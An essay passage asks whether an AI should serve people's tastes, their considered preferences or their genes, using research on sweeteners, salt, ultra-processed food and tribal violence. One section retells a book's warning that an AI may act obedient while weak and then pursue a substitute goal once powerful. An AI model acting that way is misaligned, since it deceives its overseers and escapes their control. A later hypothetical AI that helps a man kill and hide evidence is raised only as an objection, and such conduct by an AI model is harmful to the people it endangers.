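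The best-known argument of this kind is the philosopher Sharon Street's "Darwinian dilemma" (2006). She directed it at realists, who think some things are valuable whatever anyone's attitude to them. Natural selection presumably encouraged the conviction that parents ought to care for their children. A realist can say that selection had nothing to do with the truth about value, but then it would be a remarkable coincidence if selection had given us true convictions. Or the realist can say that our ancestors survived because they grasped the truth about value. Street thinks a simpler explanation is better science. Parents who cared for their children had more surviving children, and this would have happened whether or not they *ought* to have cared.

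Darwin had a similar thought in *The Descent of Man* (1871). He wrote that if people were reared under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

Debunking does not work in the same way on simple preferences. If the pill had made the man like coriander, learning about it would not show that he was wrong to think he liked coriander. He might be annoyed and ask for an antidote, but coriander would still taste good to him until he took it. A debunking argument can still apply to the claim that an AI *ought* to give people what they like, because that claim is a judgement about value.

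A global debunking argument casts doubt on all value judgements, so, like Hanson's point about trusting our own judgement, it undermines the case for both targets. Dale and Saad note that designers could not avoid this problem by telling an AI to follow whatever moral theory is true, because choosing that instruction is also a value judgement. Selection cannot have directly given people the belief that they should maximise their inclusive fitness, because nobody had that concept before Hamilton. But anyone who holds this belief needs a reason for it, and if the reason is a feeling that family lines should continue, selection would have encouraged that feeling whether or not it was correct.

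Local debunking arguments challenge only some values. Dale and Saad's examples include Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer's argument that evolution undercuts egoistic values but not impartial concern for everyone's good, and François Jaquet's argument that it undercuts our favouritism towards our own species. In these arguments, a value's having helped our ancestors' genes to spread is a reason to distrust it. It would be strange to accept that reasoning and then make the spread of genes an AI's goal. But if de Lazari-Radek and Singer are right, there is also less reason to serve the woman's self-interested preferences, and the AI should perhaps give everyone's good equal weight.

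Street's own conclusion is more favorable to preferences. She rejects realism and holds that value depends on the attitudes of those who value things. On this view, a woman's attitudes can make things valuable for her, but her genes have no attitudes, so no value can come from them. Dale and Saad doubt that this view protects values from debunking, partly because the view itself is a product of evolved minds. They also show that facts about evolution could matter even if the view were true. Suppose someone believes that wasting food is always wrong, but would give up the belief if she knew all the facts about how it evolved and reflected on them. If moral truth depends on what survives such reflection, learning those facts gives her a reason to think she was mistaken.

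An AI that served people's considered preferences would therefore need to take debunking arguments into account, but it should not act on every one that seemed persuasive. Dale and Saad imagine training an AI to accept Jaquet's argument, which traces our favouritism towards humans to tribal feelings. The AI might then discard other values with the same origin, perhaps including the importance of friends and family. A woman who heard the argument might stop eating meat and still love her sister more than a stranger, and an AI that served her considered preferences would have to respect both responses.

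## What do tastes for sugar, fat and salt, and the use of artificial sweeteners, show?

Food is the most common example in this debate. Our ancestors needed energy and salt, so selection gave us a liking for sweet, fatty and salty foods. Shops now sell these foods cheaply, and many people eat enough of them to become ill. But it is hard to say exactly what these tastes evolved to obtain, and the illnesses often come at an age when they hardly affect the spread of anyone's genes. Both points weaken the case for an AI providing what the tastes evolved to obtain, even if people would enjoy something else more.

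### How good a guide is sweetness?

Sugar has a strong taste, while starch, which supplies just as much energy, has almost none. Ramirez (1990), in *Why Do Sugars Taste Good?*, found surprisingly little evidence for the usual explanation of why we like sweetness, which is that it led our ancestors to energy. European grapes are about 16 per cent sugar and contain 0.71 kcal per gram, while a California avocado is less than 1 per cent sugar but contains 1.77 kcal per gram. Nuts and seeds have less sugar than fruit but, on average, about eleven times as much energy per gram.

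Sweetness is a poor measure of energy even among sugars. Glucose and table sugar contain nearly the same energy per gram, but people need more than twice as much glucose as table sugar in a glass of water before they recognise it as sweet. Sour, bitter and salty substances also make a food taste less sweet without removing any energy.

Ramirez suggests that mammals like sugar because it is common in plants and easy to detect. Sugar dissolves in water and binds readily to taste receptors, whereas raw starch forms tightly packed crystals that do not. On this view, sweetness is a sign that a plant may be edible, but it reveals very little about how nourishing the plant is.

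Ramirez admits that his argument assumes an inborn liking for sweetness, for which he had strong genetic evidence only in some rodents. Newborn babies suck eagerly at sweetened water, which supports the assumption. He also allows that sweetness may be a better guide for an animal that specialises in honey. Humans may partly fit this exception. The Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, rank honey above their other foods, and it has about six times as much energy per gram as the average fruit in Ramirez's data.

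There are at least two explanations of why the taste for sweetness evolved, either to help find energy or to help find edible plants. An AI that tried to serve the taste's original function would have to choose between them.

### Fat and salt

Fat contains about 9 kcal per gram, more than twice as much as sugar or protein. Ahlstrom et al. (2017) describe our ancestors as nomadic foragers who used a lot of energy and could not count on finding food. These conditions probably favoured people who liked foods high in fat and sugar and whose bodies stored the surplus as fat.

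This is plausible, but it explains a general liking for rich food and doesn't specify how much fat a person should want today. Fat is also hard to taste directly. People recognise it largely by texture and smell, so manufacturers can make low-fat yoghurt seem creamy by thickening it with starch.

Salt is different because the appetite for it can follow the body's needs. Nerves and muscles need sodium, and most plants contain little of it. In 1940 two doctors in Baltimore described a three-year-old boy who ate salt by the spoonful and whose first words included "salt". A hospital put him on an ordinary diet, and he died within about a week. His adrenal glands were diseased, so his body could not hold on to sodium, and the extra salt he ate had been keeping him alive.

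But healthy people also crave salt, and they eat far more than they need. The World Health Organization estimates that adults eat nearly 11 grams a day on average and recommends less than 5. The Yanomami of the Amazon traditionally ate well under one gram a day, and their blood pressure hardly rose with age.

A liking for salt can also change. In a small study from 1982, people who kept to a low-sodium diet for five months came to prefer less salt in their soup. An AI that recorded how salty a person liked their soup before such a diet might therefore be wrong about their taste afterward.

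### Do people want the food they overeat?

In 2019 Kevin Hall and his colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health published a trial of ultra-processed food, meaning industrial products made largely from ingredients that home cooks rarely use. Twenty adults lived on a hospital ward for 28 days, eating an ultra-processed diet for two weeks and an unprocessed one for two weeks, in random order. According to *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, a later analysis of the trial, the researchers matched the diets for calories, sugar, fat, sodium and fibre. They served twice as much food as each person was likely to need and weighed the leftovers.

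When people could eat as much or as little as they liked, they ate about 508 kcal a day more on an ultra-processed diet than on one that was not ultra-processed, according to *Ultra-processed foods consumption and health-related outcomes*, a review of diet trials. They gained 0.9 kg in two weeks on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kg in two weeks on the other.

*Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing?* notes that the participants rated the two diets as equally pleasant, so better taste probably doesn't explain why they ate more on the ultra-processed one. An AI that learned from how much people ate would infer that they preferred the ultra-processed diet, while one that learned from their ratings would infer that they had no preference. The extra 508 kcal may show only that some foods are easier to keep eating. In support of this, *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from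 ultraprocessed diets* compared two diets that were both about 95 per cent ultra-processed and found that how fast people could eat the food affected how much they ate.

The psychologist Jeffrey Brunstrom suspects that people, like some animals, also use flavour as a guide to vitamins and minerals. If so, the flavourings in crisps and fizzy drinks may give them a false "sheen" of nutrition, as his co-author, the writer Mark Schatzker, put it in Medical Xpress (2022). This is still a hypothesis, but if it is right, people have inherited more sensible tastes than the usual account of sugar and fat implies.

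Hall's trial was small and short, and the two menus differed in more than processing. *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence* points out that one might offer ravioli where the other offered baked cod. Dicken and colleagues (2025) ran a longer trial outside hospital, reported in *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*. In it, 55 adults in England, all overweight or obese, spent eight weeks on each diet, and both diets followed the government's healthy-eating guide. Participants again ate as much as they wanted. They lost 2.06 per cent of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05 per cent on the ultra-processed one. For someone who weighs 90 kg, that is about 1.9 kg compared with 0.9 kg.

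The results for health were less clear. *Ultra-processed food exposure and health outcomes* reports that LDL cholesterol, the kind that clogs arteries, fell less on the minimally processed diet. *A Critical Review of the Science on "Highly" Processed Food Intake* does not combine the results of the nine published trials because it found so many problems in them. The trials suggest that people can eat more than is good for them without enjoying it more, but they do not justify an AI in throwing out all packaged food.

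### A heart attack at seventy

A liking for fat can lead to heart disease. If the liking evolved as a means to spreading genes, whether it is foolish for an AI to keep satisfying it depends on how much the disease reduces that spread. A heart attack at seventy may reduce it very little, because most people that age have already had their children.

Selection acts very weakly against a gene that kills people after they have had their last child. Suppose a woman in an ancestral population would have six children if she lived long enough, at the ages of 20, 24, 28, 32, 36 and 40. If a gene killed her at 30, she would have three fewer children. If it killed her at 38, she would have one fewer, and if it killed her at 70, she would still have all six. Selection would act strongly against the first gene and much less strongly against the second. It would act against the third only if her death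 reduced the number of surviving children her relatives had. The biologist Peter Medawar made this point in the mid-twentieth century to explain why bodies deteriorate with age, and Hamilton later worked out the mathematics.

George Williams, another biologist, added in 1957 that selection can favour a gene that helps its carriers when they are young even if it harms them when they are old. For example, a gene that made people store fat easily might have helped a woman conceive at 25 during a hungry year. It could then have spread even if it gave her heart disease at 65.

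Older people can still help spread their genes. Records from Finland and Canada in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries show that women had about two extra grandchildren for each decade they lived past fifty. This is a large effect, because two grandchildren carry on average as many copies of a woman's genes as one child, though some families may have had both longer lives and more children because they were healthier. But in rich countries today, a grandchild's survival rarely depends on a grandmother. Diet also affects fertility earlier in life, since both obesity and severe thinness can stop a woman from ovulating. An AI that aimed to spread a woman's genes might therefore watch her diet closely while she was trying to have children and neglect it soon afterwards, just as her risk of a heart attack began to rise.

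Most people who worry about their arteries are worried about their health, which is a different standard from both taste and the spread of genes. People often hold themselves to this standard. Between 2013 and 2016, about half of American adults said they had tried to lose weight in the previous year. Some of them probably cared more about their looks than their health, but many people who crave cake also want to eat less of it. In a review of Stanovich's book, the psychologist Susan Blackmore reports that he uses this conflict as an example of when we should side with our reasoned judgement against an impulse.

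Health can also conflict with the considered preferences of people who don't adopt it as their standard. A man of eighty-eight with heart disease might know the risks and still prefer bacon every morning to living a few months longer. An assistant that aimed only at his health would keep the bacon from him. One that served his considered preferences would cook it, and one that served his genes would have almost no reason to choose one over the other.

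### Ice cream, or lard and sugar?

It is also unclear what people enjoy. In an online discussion of Stanovich's book, two participants disagreed about whether someone who eats ice cream values the ice cream itself or only its fat and sugar.

The first participant argued that genes give people desires for fat and sugar, and that people learn to associate ice cream with these nutrients. In reinforcement learning terms, these desires are part of a person's innate reward function, the inborn likes and dislikes from which people learn their other values. Ice cream is a learned means to fat and sugar.

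The second replied that we could just as easily say that people desire calories and vitamin C, or survival and reproduction. He doubted that any of these descriptions could be the true one until the person being described endorsed it. As a test, he suggested taking away someone's ice cream and offering them lard and sugar instead.

The first participant rightly said that people have no craving for vitamin C, which is why sailors with scurvy did not know what they lacked. So we can't assume that people desire every useful nutrient. He added that fat and sugar were only examples, and that the inborn rewards might include texture, contrast and variety. That helps with the lard example, since lard has the wrong texture. But it also weakens his position, because each feature he adds brings the list closer to a description of ice cream.

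The two may have been answering different questions. The first explained how a person comes to like ice cream, and he may well be right, while the second asked what would satisfy her once she does. She might have learned to love her grandmother's house because of the cakes there, but a bakery wouldn't necessarily be just as good. An AI serving her should go by what she accepts as a substitute, which it can find out only by offering her things or asking.

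Eliezer Yudkowsky once wrote that an alien who knew only how human tastes evolved might expect us to eat raw bear fat with honey and salt flakes, and he and Nate Soares used the example in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *And it was surprisingly good* describes how a blogger tried a version of this, serving rendered bear fat with honey and salt to about ten people at a writing retreat. Six of them scored both the snack and, from memory, ice cream. Three scored ice cream higher, two scored the bear fat higher, and one gave both ten out of ten.

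Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He guessed that some of his admirers were determined to prove him wrong, and asked why nobody sold the snack if it was so good. Others replied that bears are much harder to farm than cows. Another commenter pointed out that a large helping of pure fat makes people feel sick, while cream, in which the fat is already dispersed in water, is easier to digest.

Six volunteers at one event cannot tell us much about people in general, but their replies show why sales figures are poor evidence of what people like, because shops can sell only what somebody can produce. The scores also suggest that people care about more than whether a food is fatty, sweet and salty. Both snacks had fat and sugar, yet five of the six preferred one to the other, and they disagreed about which.

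### Sweetness without sugar

Ice cream gives people the taste and more energy than they need. Artificial sweeteners give them the taste with almost no calories. Sucralose, for example, is several hundred times as sweet as table sugar, so a drink needs only a trace of it. A person who wants only the sweetness gets all she wants, but the mechanism that made her want it involves more than her tongue.

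Mice prefer sugar to sweetener, and people generally do too. In *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell*, Buchanan, Rupprecht, Kaelberer and colleagues (2022) traced this preference in mice to cells in the first part of the small intestine. These cells, called neuropod cells, connect to the vagus nerve, which runs to the brain, and can send a signal within seconds.

*The sweet spot*, a summary by the US government's diabetes institute (NIDDK), describes the experiments. The researchers grew miniature pieces of intestine from mouse and human cells. Sugar made the neuropod cells release one chemical messenger, glutamate, and sweetener made them release another, ATP. To test whether these signals affected behaviour, the researchers bred mice whose neuropod cells they could switch off with light, delivered through a flexible optical fibre in the gut. With the cells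 switched off, the mice no longer preferred sugar to sweetener. Light of a neutral colour had no such effect. A drug that blocked the glutamate signal in the gut also weakened the preference.

Mice have a second check on their food, after the tongue. Cells in the gut also respond to signs of nutrition, and they can also be fooled. *From Epithelial Sensing to Visceral Pain*, a review of this research, reports that these cells were needed for the vagus nerve's response to a modified form of glucose, which the body absorbs in the same way as glucose but can't use for energy. Fructose, which does provide energy, produced no such response under the same conditions, so the cells don't detect calories as such.

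We also don't know how much the mechanism affects what people choose to eat. As of 2022, nobody had shown that it guides human food choices, according to *Oral Erythritol Reduces Energy Intake during a Subsequent ad libitum Test Meal*.

Some recent results suggest that, at first taste, people care mostly about sweetness. Researchers in China and Britain gave people equally sweet drinks, some with sugar and some with only sweetener, both when they were hungry and when they were full. Hungry people liked all the sweet drinks more, whether or not they contained calories, according to TranSpread's *Hunger tricks the brain into loving sweet tastes, regardless of calories* (2026). The researchers had expected hunger to increase the appeal of the sugary drinks in particular. People who habitually used sweeteners did not report different feelings from those who used sugar, though a brain region linked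 to self-control responded more strongly in the sweetener users. The study was exploratory, and one part had only 15 people in each group.

The result is consistent with the experiments on mice, because the people were rating samples by taste, while the mice were choosing what to keep drinking. If humans have the same gut mechanism, an AI that asked a woman how she liked her first sip of each drink might reach a different conclusion about which she prefers than an AI that observed which bottle she finished.

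Sweeteners also lack some of sugar's effects after a meal. FoundMyFitness' *Artificial sweetener sucralose may disrupt the brain's appetite regulation* describes an experiment in which 75 young adults drank sucralose, table sugar or plain water on three separate days. Sugar raised their blood glucose and the hormones that help people feel full, but sucralose did not. They were hungrier after sucralose than after sugar, but no hungrier than after water, so sucralose seems to have failed to reduce their hunger rather than increased it.

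### Can people lose their sweet tooth?

If people get used to whatever they eat, an AI could help a woman by serving her less sweet food until she no longer missed the sugar. Health agencies have often given similar advice. Wageningen University's *Sweet tooth* describes a trial of this idea with 180 Dutch adults. For six months, the researchers supplied about half of each person's daily food items. Sweet-tasting foods provided about 14 per cent of energy in the group given foods that did not taste sweet, 27 per cent in the group given only sweet ones, and 20.5 per cent in the group given a mixture.

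At the end, people in all three groups liked sweetness as much as before, and their weight had not changed. Urine tests for sugar and sweeteners confirmed that the groups had eaten differently.

Industry and public bodies funded the trial. The American Beverage Association and the International Sweeteners Association sat on its advisory committee, though Wageningen University says that they had no power over the design or the results and that an independent committee did. The average Dutch adult already gets 28 per cent of their energy from sweet-tasting food, so the "high" group was eating about as much as usual. The result is therefore good evidence that halving this amount for six months does not reduce a liking for sweetness, but much weaker evidence that eating more than usual would not increase it.

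An AI may therefore need to treat salt and sweetness differently. People seem to get used to less salty soup within months, so the AI could reasonably suggest that a man cut down on salt and see whether he still minds. With sugar, it should warn him that he may keep missing it, and perhaps suggest a sweetener.

It is less certain that sweeteners would help him. In 2023 the WHO advised people not to use them to control their weight. In trials, most of them short, people who used sweeteners ended up about 0.7 kg lighter than those who did not. But in studies that followed people for years, those who used more sweetener were more likely to become obese or develop type 2 diabetes or heart disease. The WHO made its recommendation conditional because people who are already gaining weight may be more likely to switch to diet drinks. The recommendation does not apply to people who already have diabetes.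 Even if an assistant told him all of this, he might still want a diet cola for the taste.

### What would the genes want about a diet drink?

Suppose a woman who drinks a can of cola a day asks her assistant whether to switch to the diet version. A regular can contains about 35 grams of sugar, or 140 kcal. To answer on behalf of her genes, the assistant would have to decide what counts as serving them, and as with the vasectomy, the answer depends on the definition it uses.

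If serving her genes means satisfying the dispositions that past selection favoured, the diet drink is fine, because it has the sweetness she is disposed to enjoy. If it means getting what sweetness used to lead to, the right choice depends on what that was. On the usual account it was energy, so she should stay with the ordinary cola. If Ramirez is right, it was edible plants, so she should eat some grapes instead of drinking either cola.

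What would spread her genes now depends on her circumstances. If she is 28 and so underweight that she has stopped ovulating, the sugar may help her conceive. If she is 28, obese and trying for a baby, the diet drink may help a little. At 65, her choice of drink will make almost no difference. If the goal is for her genes to last as long as possible, her choice doesn't matter at any age, because millions of other people carry most of the same variants.

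The woman can say much more simply that she likes the taste and wants to lose some weight. The assistant may still be unsure whether the diet drink would help her lose weight. More research could reduce that uncertainty, but it could not show which reading of her genes' supposed goal is correct.

### Sucralose as a warning about AI

Yudkowsky and Soares instead use sweeteners to show that a mind may not end up wanting the result it was trained to produce. As SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains, natural selection favoured people who ate energy-rich food, and some of their descendants deliberately buy a sweetener with no energy in it. The book suggests that something similar could happen to an AI whose makers trained it to obey them. The AI might behave obediently while it was weak, but if it became powerful enough, it might invent its own "sucralose version of subservience".

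For example, an AI trained to satisfy customers might come to want whatever accompanied customer satisfaction in its training, such as messages of thanks. It could then prefer to generate the messages itself and no longer need the customers.

Robin Hanson reviewed the book in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025). He objects that its argument proves too much. If we can learn nothing from selection and training about what a mind will later want, we should be equally afraid of our own descendants, whose values will also change. He doubts that we can learn so little from past selection.

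Falk Lieder, replying to a copy of the review, thinks our liking for sucralose was predictable. He argues that any creature with limited abilities needs detectors for useful things such as energy. These detectors check only a few features, so something that has those features but didn't exist when the detectors evolved will fool them. He concludes that researchers might be able to predict and prevent similar failures in AI. Another commenter, Erich Grunewald, agrees that the argument works for sweeteners but doubts that anyone could have predicted poetry, chess or monasteries in the same way.

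Lieder seems right that biologists could have foreseen that people would like some sweet substance without calories. Yudkowsky and Soares also seem right that biologists could not have foreseen the particular foods people buy. It is hard to be confident about an AI if we can predict only the general type of mistake it will make.

In the analogy, natural selection plays the role of an AI's designers. Unlike natural selection, designers have purposes, which an AI can fail to serve. We can therefore worry about an AI that wants a substitute for what its designers intended and still see nothing wrong with someone who likes diet cola. Neither side argues that people should give up sucralose and go back to sugar.

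### Change the food or change the appetite?

When a taste leads to harm, one way to deal with it without relying on willpower is to keep the taste and change the food. Sweeteners do this for sugar with mixed results, but the evidence for salt substitutes is better.

The Salt Substitute and Stroke Study, published in 2021, followed nearly 21,000 people in 600 villages in rural China for about five years. Participants had already had a stroke, or were at least 60 and had high blood pressure. In half of the villages, the researchers gave participants a substitute in which potassium chloride replaced a quarter of the ordinary salt. It tastes much like ordinary salt, and people used it in the same way. Those given the substitute had about 29 strokes per 1,000 people each year, compared with about 34 in the other villages. They also had about 39 deaths per 1,000 each year, compared with about 45.

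Potassium can be dangerous for people with serious kidney disease, and the trial excluded them. Most other people lose almost no pleasure by switching to the salt substitute. The participants' average age was 65, so very few of them were likely to have more children. An AI that aimed to spread their genes would have had little reason to recommend the substitute, although it prevented about five deaths a year for every 1,000 people who used it.

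The other approach is to change the appetite. Semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, imitates GLP-1, a hormone the gut releases after a meal. In a trial of 72 adults with obesity, those who had taken it for 20 weeks ate about a third less at a lunch where they could eat as much as they liked, and they reported fewer cravings. In a 68-week trial of nearly 2,000 people, those on the drug lost 14.9 per cent of their weight, compared with 2.4 per cent for those on a placebo. A third trial followed more than 17,000 people aged 45 or over who were overweight and already had heart disease. Over about three years, 6.5 per cent of those on semaglutide had a heart attack or stroke, or died of cardiovascular disease, compared with 8 per cent of those on a placebo.

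The drug can cause nausea and other side effects, and it raises a problem that salt substitutes do not. An AI that found it easier to reduce people's appetites than to satisfy them might recommend the drug to everyone. The man who loves his bacon is glad to have that appetite, and taking it away would not satisfy him.

Other people want the change. A woman who thinks about food all day and wishes she didn't has a felt preference for eating and a considered preference for wanting to eat less. The drug weakens the felt preference, which helps her satisfy the considered one. This is acceptable because she has asked for it, knowing what it does. The assistant would be manipulating her if it had chosen the change for her and then talked her into it.

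She can also reverse the decision if she misses looking forward to dinner. Her appetite will probably come back when she stops taking semaglutide. Within a year of stopping, people in the 68-week trial regained about two thirds of the weight they had lost, which is discouraging for someone who hoped to take the drug briefly and stay thin.

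## What does violence show?

An AI that served a person's genes would mostly harm her by neglect where food is concerned, but with violence it might harm other people as well. If killing a rival would help a man leave more descendants, such an AI would have a reason to help him do it. How much this matters depends partly on whether violence has ever helped people spread their genes.

### How old is killing?

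Killing can help some animals reproduce. When male lions take over a pride, they often kill the cubs. The mothers then come into heat sooner, and the new males father the next litter.

*The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence* (Gómez, Verdú and colleagues, 2016) estimates the percentage of deaths caused by members of the same species, using data on 1,024 species of mammals and more than 600 human populations from the Old Stone Age to the present. These include deaths from war, murder, infanticide and execution. The average for mammals was 0.3 per cent, but related species tend to have similar rates, and primates kill each other more than most mammals do. The researchers predicted from our place in the family tree that about 2 per cent of human deaths would be killings by other humans.

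The rate in prehistoric bands and tribes was close to this prediction. The rate was higher in most later periods, then fell sharply in modern times. Societies with a state had lower rates than the prediction.

These results suggest that human violence has deep roots, but not that killers left more descendants than other people, because the researchers counted deaths, not the killers' children. A species can also inherit a tendency that no longer helps it. Even close relatives can differ: chimpanzees kill each other much more often than bonobos do, though the two species are equally closely related to us. Gómez and colleagues say that whether violence raises fitness depends on ecology and culture.

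### Did Yanomamö killers have more children?

To find out whether killing helps men spread their genes, researchers need to compare killers with other men in the same society. The best-known comparison is in the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's *Life Histories, Blood Revenge, and Warfare in a Tribal Population* (1988). He studied the Yanomamö of the Venezuelan and Brazilian rainforest for 23 years. In the dozen villages he analysed, violence caused about 30 per cent of deaths among adult men. Most raids were revenge for an earlier killing, and people usually said the original quarrel had been about women.

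A Yanomamö man who has killed must go through a purification ritual, after which he is called an *unokai*. Everyone who shot an arrow into the victim must do this, so several men can become *unokai* through one death. Chagnon counted 137 living *unokai*, 60 per cent of whom had taken part in only one killing. They averaged 1.63 wives, compared with 0.63 for other men, and had about three times as many children.

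| Age | *Unokai* | Their average number of children | Other men | Their average number of children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–24 | 5 | 1.00 | 78 | 0.18 |
| 25–30 | 14 | 1.57 | 58 | 0.86 |
| 31–40 | 43 | 2.83 | 61 | 2.02 |
| Over 40 | 75 | 6.99 | 46 | 4.19 |
| All | 137 | 4.91 | 243 | 1.59 |

The overall averages exaggerate the difference, because more than half of the *unokai* were over 40, compared with about a fifth of the other men. If the other men had had the same age distribution as the *unokai*, they would have averaged about 3.0 children instead of 1.6, and the *unokai*'s lead would have fallen from 3.3 children to 1.9. Even 1.9 may be too high, because the oldest age group has no upper limit and the *unokai* in it may have been older than the other men in it. The anthropologist Douglas Fry calculated that a stricter correction for age removes at least 56 per cent of the original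 lead.

Fry's estimate falls further when he allows for headmen, who often have several wives. All the headmen in Chagnon's study were *unokai*. But if killing helps a man become a headman, this second correction removes part of the effect Chagnon was trying to measure.

A more serious problem is that Chagnon compared only living men. *Yanomami Warfare*, a partial defence of his work, attributes this objection to the anthropologist Brian Ferguson. Suppose five of ten raiders die childless, and the other five survive and have five children each. Counting only the survivors would give raiders an average of five children, when the true average is 2.5.

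Chagnon had considered this possibility. He looked at 15 recent killings and found that four of the victims were women and nine were men under 30. He thought that few if any of them had killed anyone, but he did not have their histories. He also admitted that he could only speculate about why the *unokai* had more children. They were no more likely than other men to come from large families, and they had lost about as many close relatives to violence, so a reputation for revenge did not seem to protect their kin.

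Other critics question the comparison itself. Albert, in *On Yanomami Warfare*, disputes both the claim that *unokai* status raises a man's reproductive success and Chagnon's measure of how violent the Yanomamö are. *History Explanation and War among the Yanomami* (2015) rejects the idea that reproductive competition drives their wars, and denies that they lived untouched by outside history. If outsiders had already changed how the Yanomamö fought, Chagnon's figures are weaker evidence about the conditions in which human tempers evolved.

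### Why the Waorani were different

The Waorani of Ecuador were even more violent than the Yanomamö. They numbered about 500 at their first peaceful contact with outsiders in 1958. For *Life histories, blood revenge, and reproductive success among the Waorani of Ecuador* (2009), Beckerman, Erickson and colleagues interviewed 121 elders about their families and the raids they remembered. The researchers compiled the raiding histories of 95 men, including some who had since died, and ranked the men's aggression by how many raids each had joined.

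The more aggressive Waorani men did not have more wives or children, according to *Warriors do not always get the girl* (2009), the university's summary of the study. Their wives and children did not live longer, and fewer of their children survived to reproductive age. The researchers suggest that the timing of revenge explains the difference between the Waorani and the Yanomamö, who had peaceful periods between wars in which a successful warrior could marry and raise children. The Waorani had no such breaks and might start a raid over something that had happened in their grandparents' time.

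Robarchek and Robarchek, two other anthropologists who had worked with the Waorani, had reported in *Darkness in El Dorado Controversy* that men who had killed more people did have more wives and children, but they denied that the killing was the cause. Men who lived longer had time for more killings, more marriages and more children. Fierceness did not help men live longer, since nearly 70 per cent of those with three or more killings died by homicide, compared with 32 per cent of those with fewer. The fiercer men were also nearly three times as likely to lose a wife to a raid, and those who survived often remarried, so a man's large number of wives could reflect how many had died.

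Violence seems to have been better for reproduction among the Nyangatom, who herd livestock in East Africa and raid their neighbours for more. A man needs at least 30 cattle to marry. In *Warfare and reproductive success in a tribal population*, Glowacki and Wrangham studied 120 men. Among the 91 younger ones, those who raided more did not have more wives or children. Among the 29 elders, the 11 whom others remembered as great raiders had more of both. By custom, young men give the cattle they capture to older relatives and can claim a share only later, which Glowacki and Wrangham think explains the delay. The sample of elders is small, though, and it leaves out raiders who died young. People may also remember a man with five wives as a greater raider than he was.

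Together, these studies suggest that violence has sometimes raised men's fitness and sometimes lowered it, depending on how their enemies retaliated and what the survivors could gain.

### An AI that helps when violence pays

An AI that aimed to spread a Waorani man's genes would probably have told him to stay home from raids. The same AI might have told a young Nyangatom man to join the next cattle raid, and helped him plan it. Harm to the cattle's owners, or to anyone who died defending the herd, would count only if it left him with fewer descendants.

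This is a strong objection to the genetic target. A defender could reply that violence rarely helps spread a person's genes under modern law. A man who kills a rival may spend the years in which he could have had children in prison, and women may avoid him after his release. In a country with working courts, an AI that aimed to spread his genes would therefore usually advise him against murder.

The reply may be correct, but it makes the ban on murder depend on the chance of punishment. Suppose a man would have 0.5 more children if he killed a rival and got away with it, and 1.5 fewer if a court convicted him. If *p* is the chance of conviction, his expected gain is

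0.5(1 − *p*) − 1.5*p* = 0.5 − 2*p*

Killing raises his expected number of children whenever *p* is below 25 per cent. If *p* is 60 per cent, he can expect 0.7 fewer children, so an AI that aims to spread his genes should tell him not to kill. But a capable AI might be able to hide the evidence and provide an alibi. If that reduced *p* to 20 per cent, he could expect 0.1 more children, and the AI should help him. So the law restrains such an AI less if it is good at helping people evade the law.

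The law protects people badly in a civil war or where the police take bribes, and it may not apply to a ruler at all. No court was going to convict Genghis Khan, for example. In 2003 geneticists reported that about 8 per cent of the men in a large region of Asia carried closely related Y chromosomes, and suggested that he and his male relatives had spread this lineage through conquest and the privileges that followed. The link to him is uncertain because nobody has his DNA to compare.

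People can want laws against violence for reasons that have nothing to do with their fitness. In 1987, a young Yanomamö man training as a nurse in the territorial capital discovered that the town had police. Chagnon relates that the man, who wanted nothing to do with raiding, urged the governor in person to send law and police to his people so that they could stop killing each other and living in fear. An AI that served him would have helped him write to the governor, while one that served his genes would first have had to work out whether peace or war would give him more descendants.

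### Can an AI serve everyone's genes at once?

A defender might say that the AI in these examples goes wrong because it serves only one man. His victims have genes too, so an AI that served everyone's genes would have a reason to protect the victims. But the designer would then have to add up the interests of different people's genes, as well as settle the conflicts within each person's genome.

Natural selection favours variants that become more common than their rivals, so the designer might measure a variant's interest by its share. Take a place in the genome, or *locus*, where people can have any of *k* variants, with shares *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₖ. Every copy is one of these variants, so

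*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₖ = 1

This is true before and after the AI acts, so no policy can raise the total, and any gain for one variant must come from the others.

Suppose 100 people carry 200 copies of a gene, of which 120 are variant A and 80 are variant B. A massacre then kills 20 people who each have two copies of B. This leaves 120 copies of A and 40 of B, so A's share rises from 60 to 75 per cent and B's falls from 40 to 25 per cent. The two shares still add up to 100 per cent. They would also add up to 100 per cent after a medicine saved equal proportions of both kinds of carriers, so an AI that used this total as its measure would have no reason to prefer the medicine to the massacre.

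If the designer gave each copy a vote instead of each variant, the result would favour the massacre, because 120 copies belong to a variant that gained 15 points and only 80 to one that lost 15. This method always favours the spread of whichever of two variants is already more common.

If the designer measures interests by the number of copies, the total can rise, and the massacre counts as a loss because it removes 40 copies. But each person has two copies of the gene, whichever variants they are, so the total is twice the number of people. An AI that maximised it would aim for the largest possible population. It would choose twelve billion hungry people over ten billion comfortable ones, have a reason to pressure women into having as many children as they could, and approve of a killing if one death made room for two births.

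Parfit found a similar problem for theories that add up people's well-being. They can favour an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living over a smaller one whose lives are very good, which he called the repugnant conclusion. An AI that counted gene copies could favour the larger population even if its members were miserable, because it would count a miserable life as much as a happy one.

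The two measures also give different results for peace. According to Robarchek and Robarchek, Waorani men who lived to see the end of large-scale raiding had, on average, over 50 per cent more children than those who were killed with spears. Peace was a great success for the Waorani if we count copies, but it can only have redistributed shares, since any gain in one share means a loss in others.

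Adding up what people want is difficult too, because there is no agreed way to compare the strength of one person's wish with another's. Some wishes also conflict by definition, as when two people both want to be the richest in town. But the total is not fixed, because two neighbours who both want to sleep without fear of a raid can both get their wish. An AI that served them could help them agree to a truce.

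### People want revenge too

Serving people's own preferences does not necessarily rule out violence. The Yanomamö word for what bereaved people feel means something like "anger verging on violence", and Chagnon often heard remarks such as "If my sick mother dies, I will kill some people." An AI that acted on the felt preferences of a man who said this might give him a weapon.

People feel rage outside warlike societies too. In a 1993 study of American students, most men and most women said they had fantasised about killing someone. Hardly any of them will ever kill anyone, so an AI that treated these fantasies as instructions would badly misread them.

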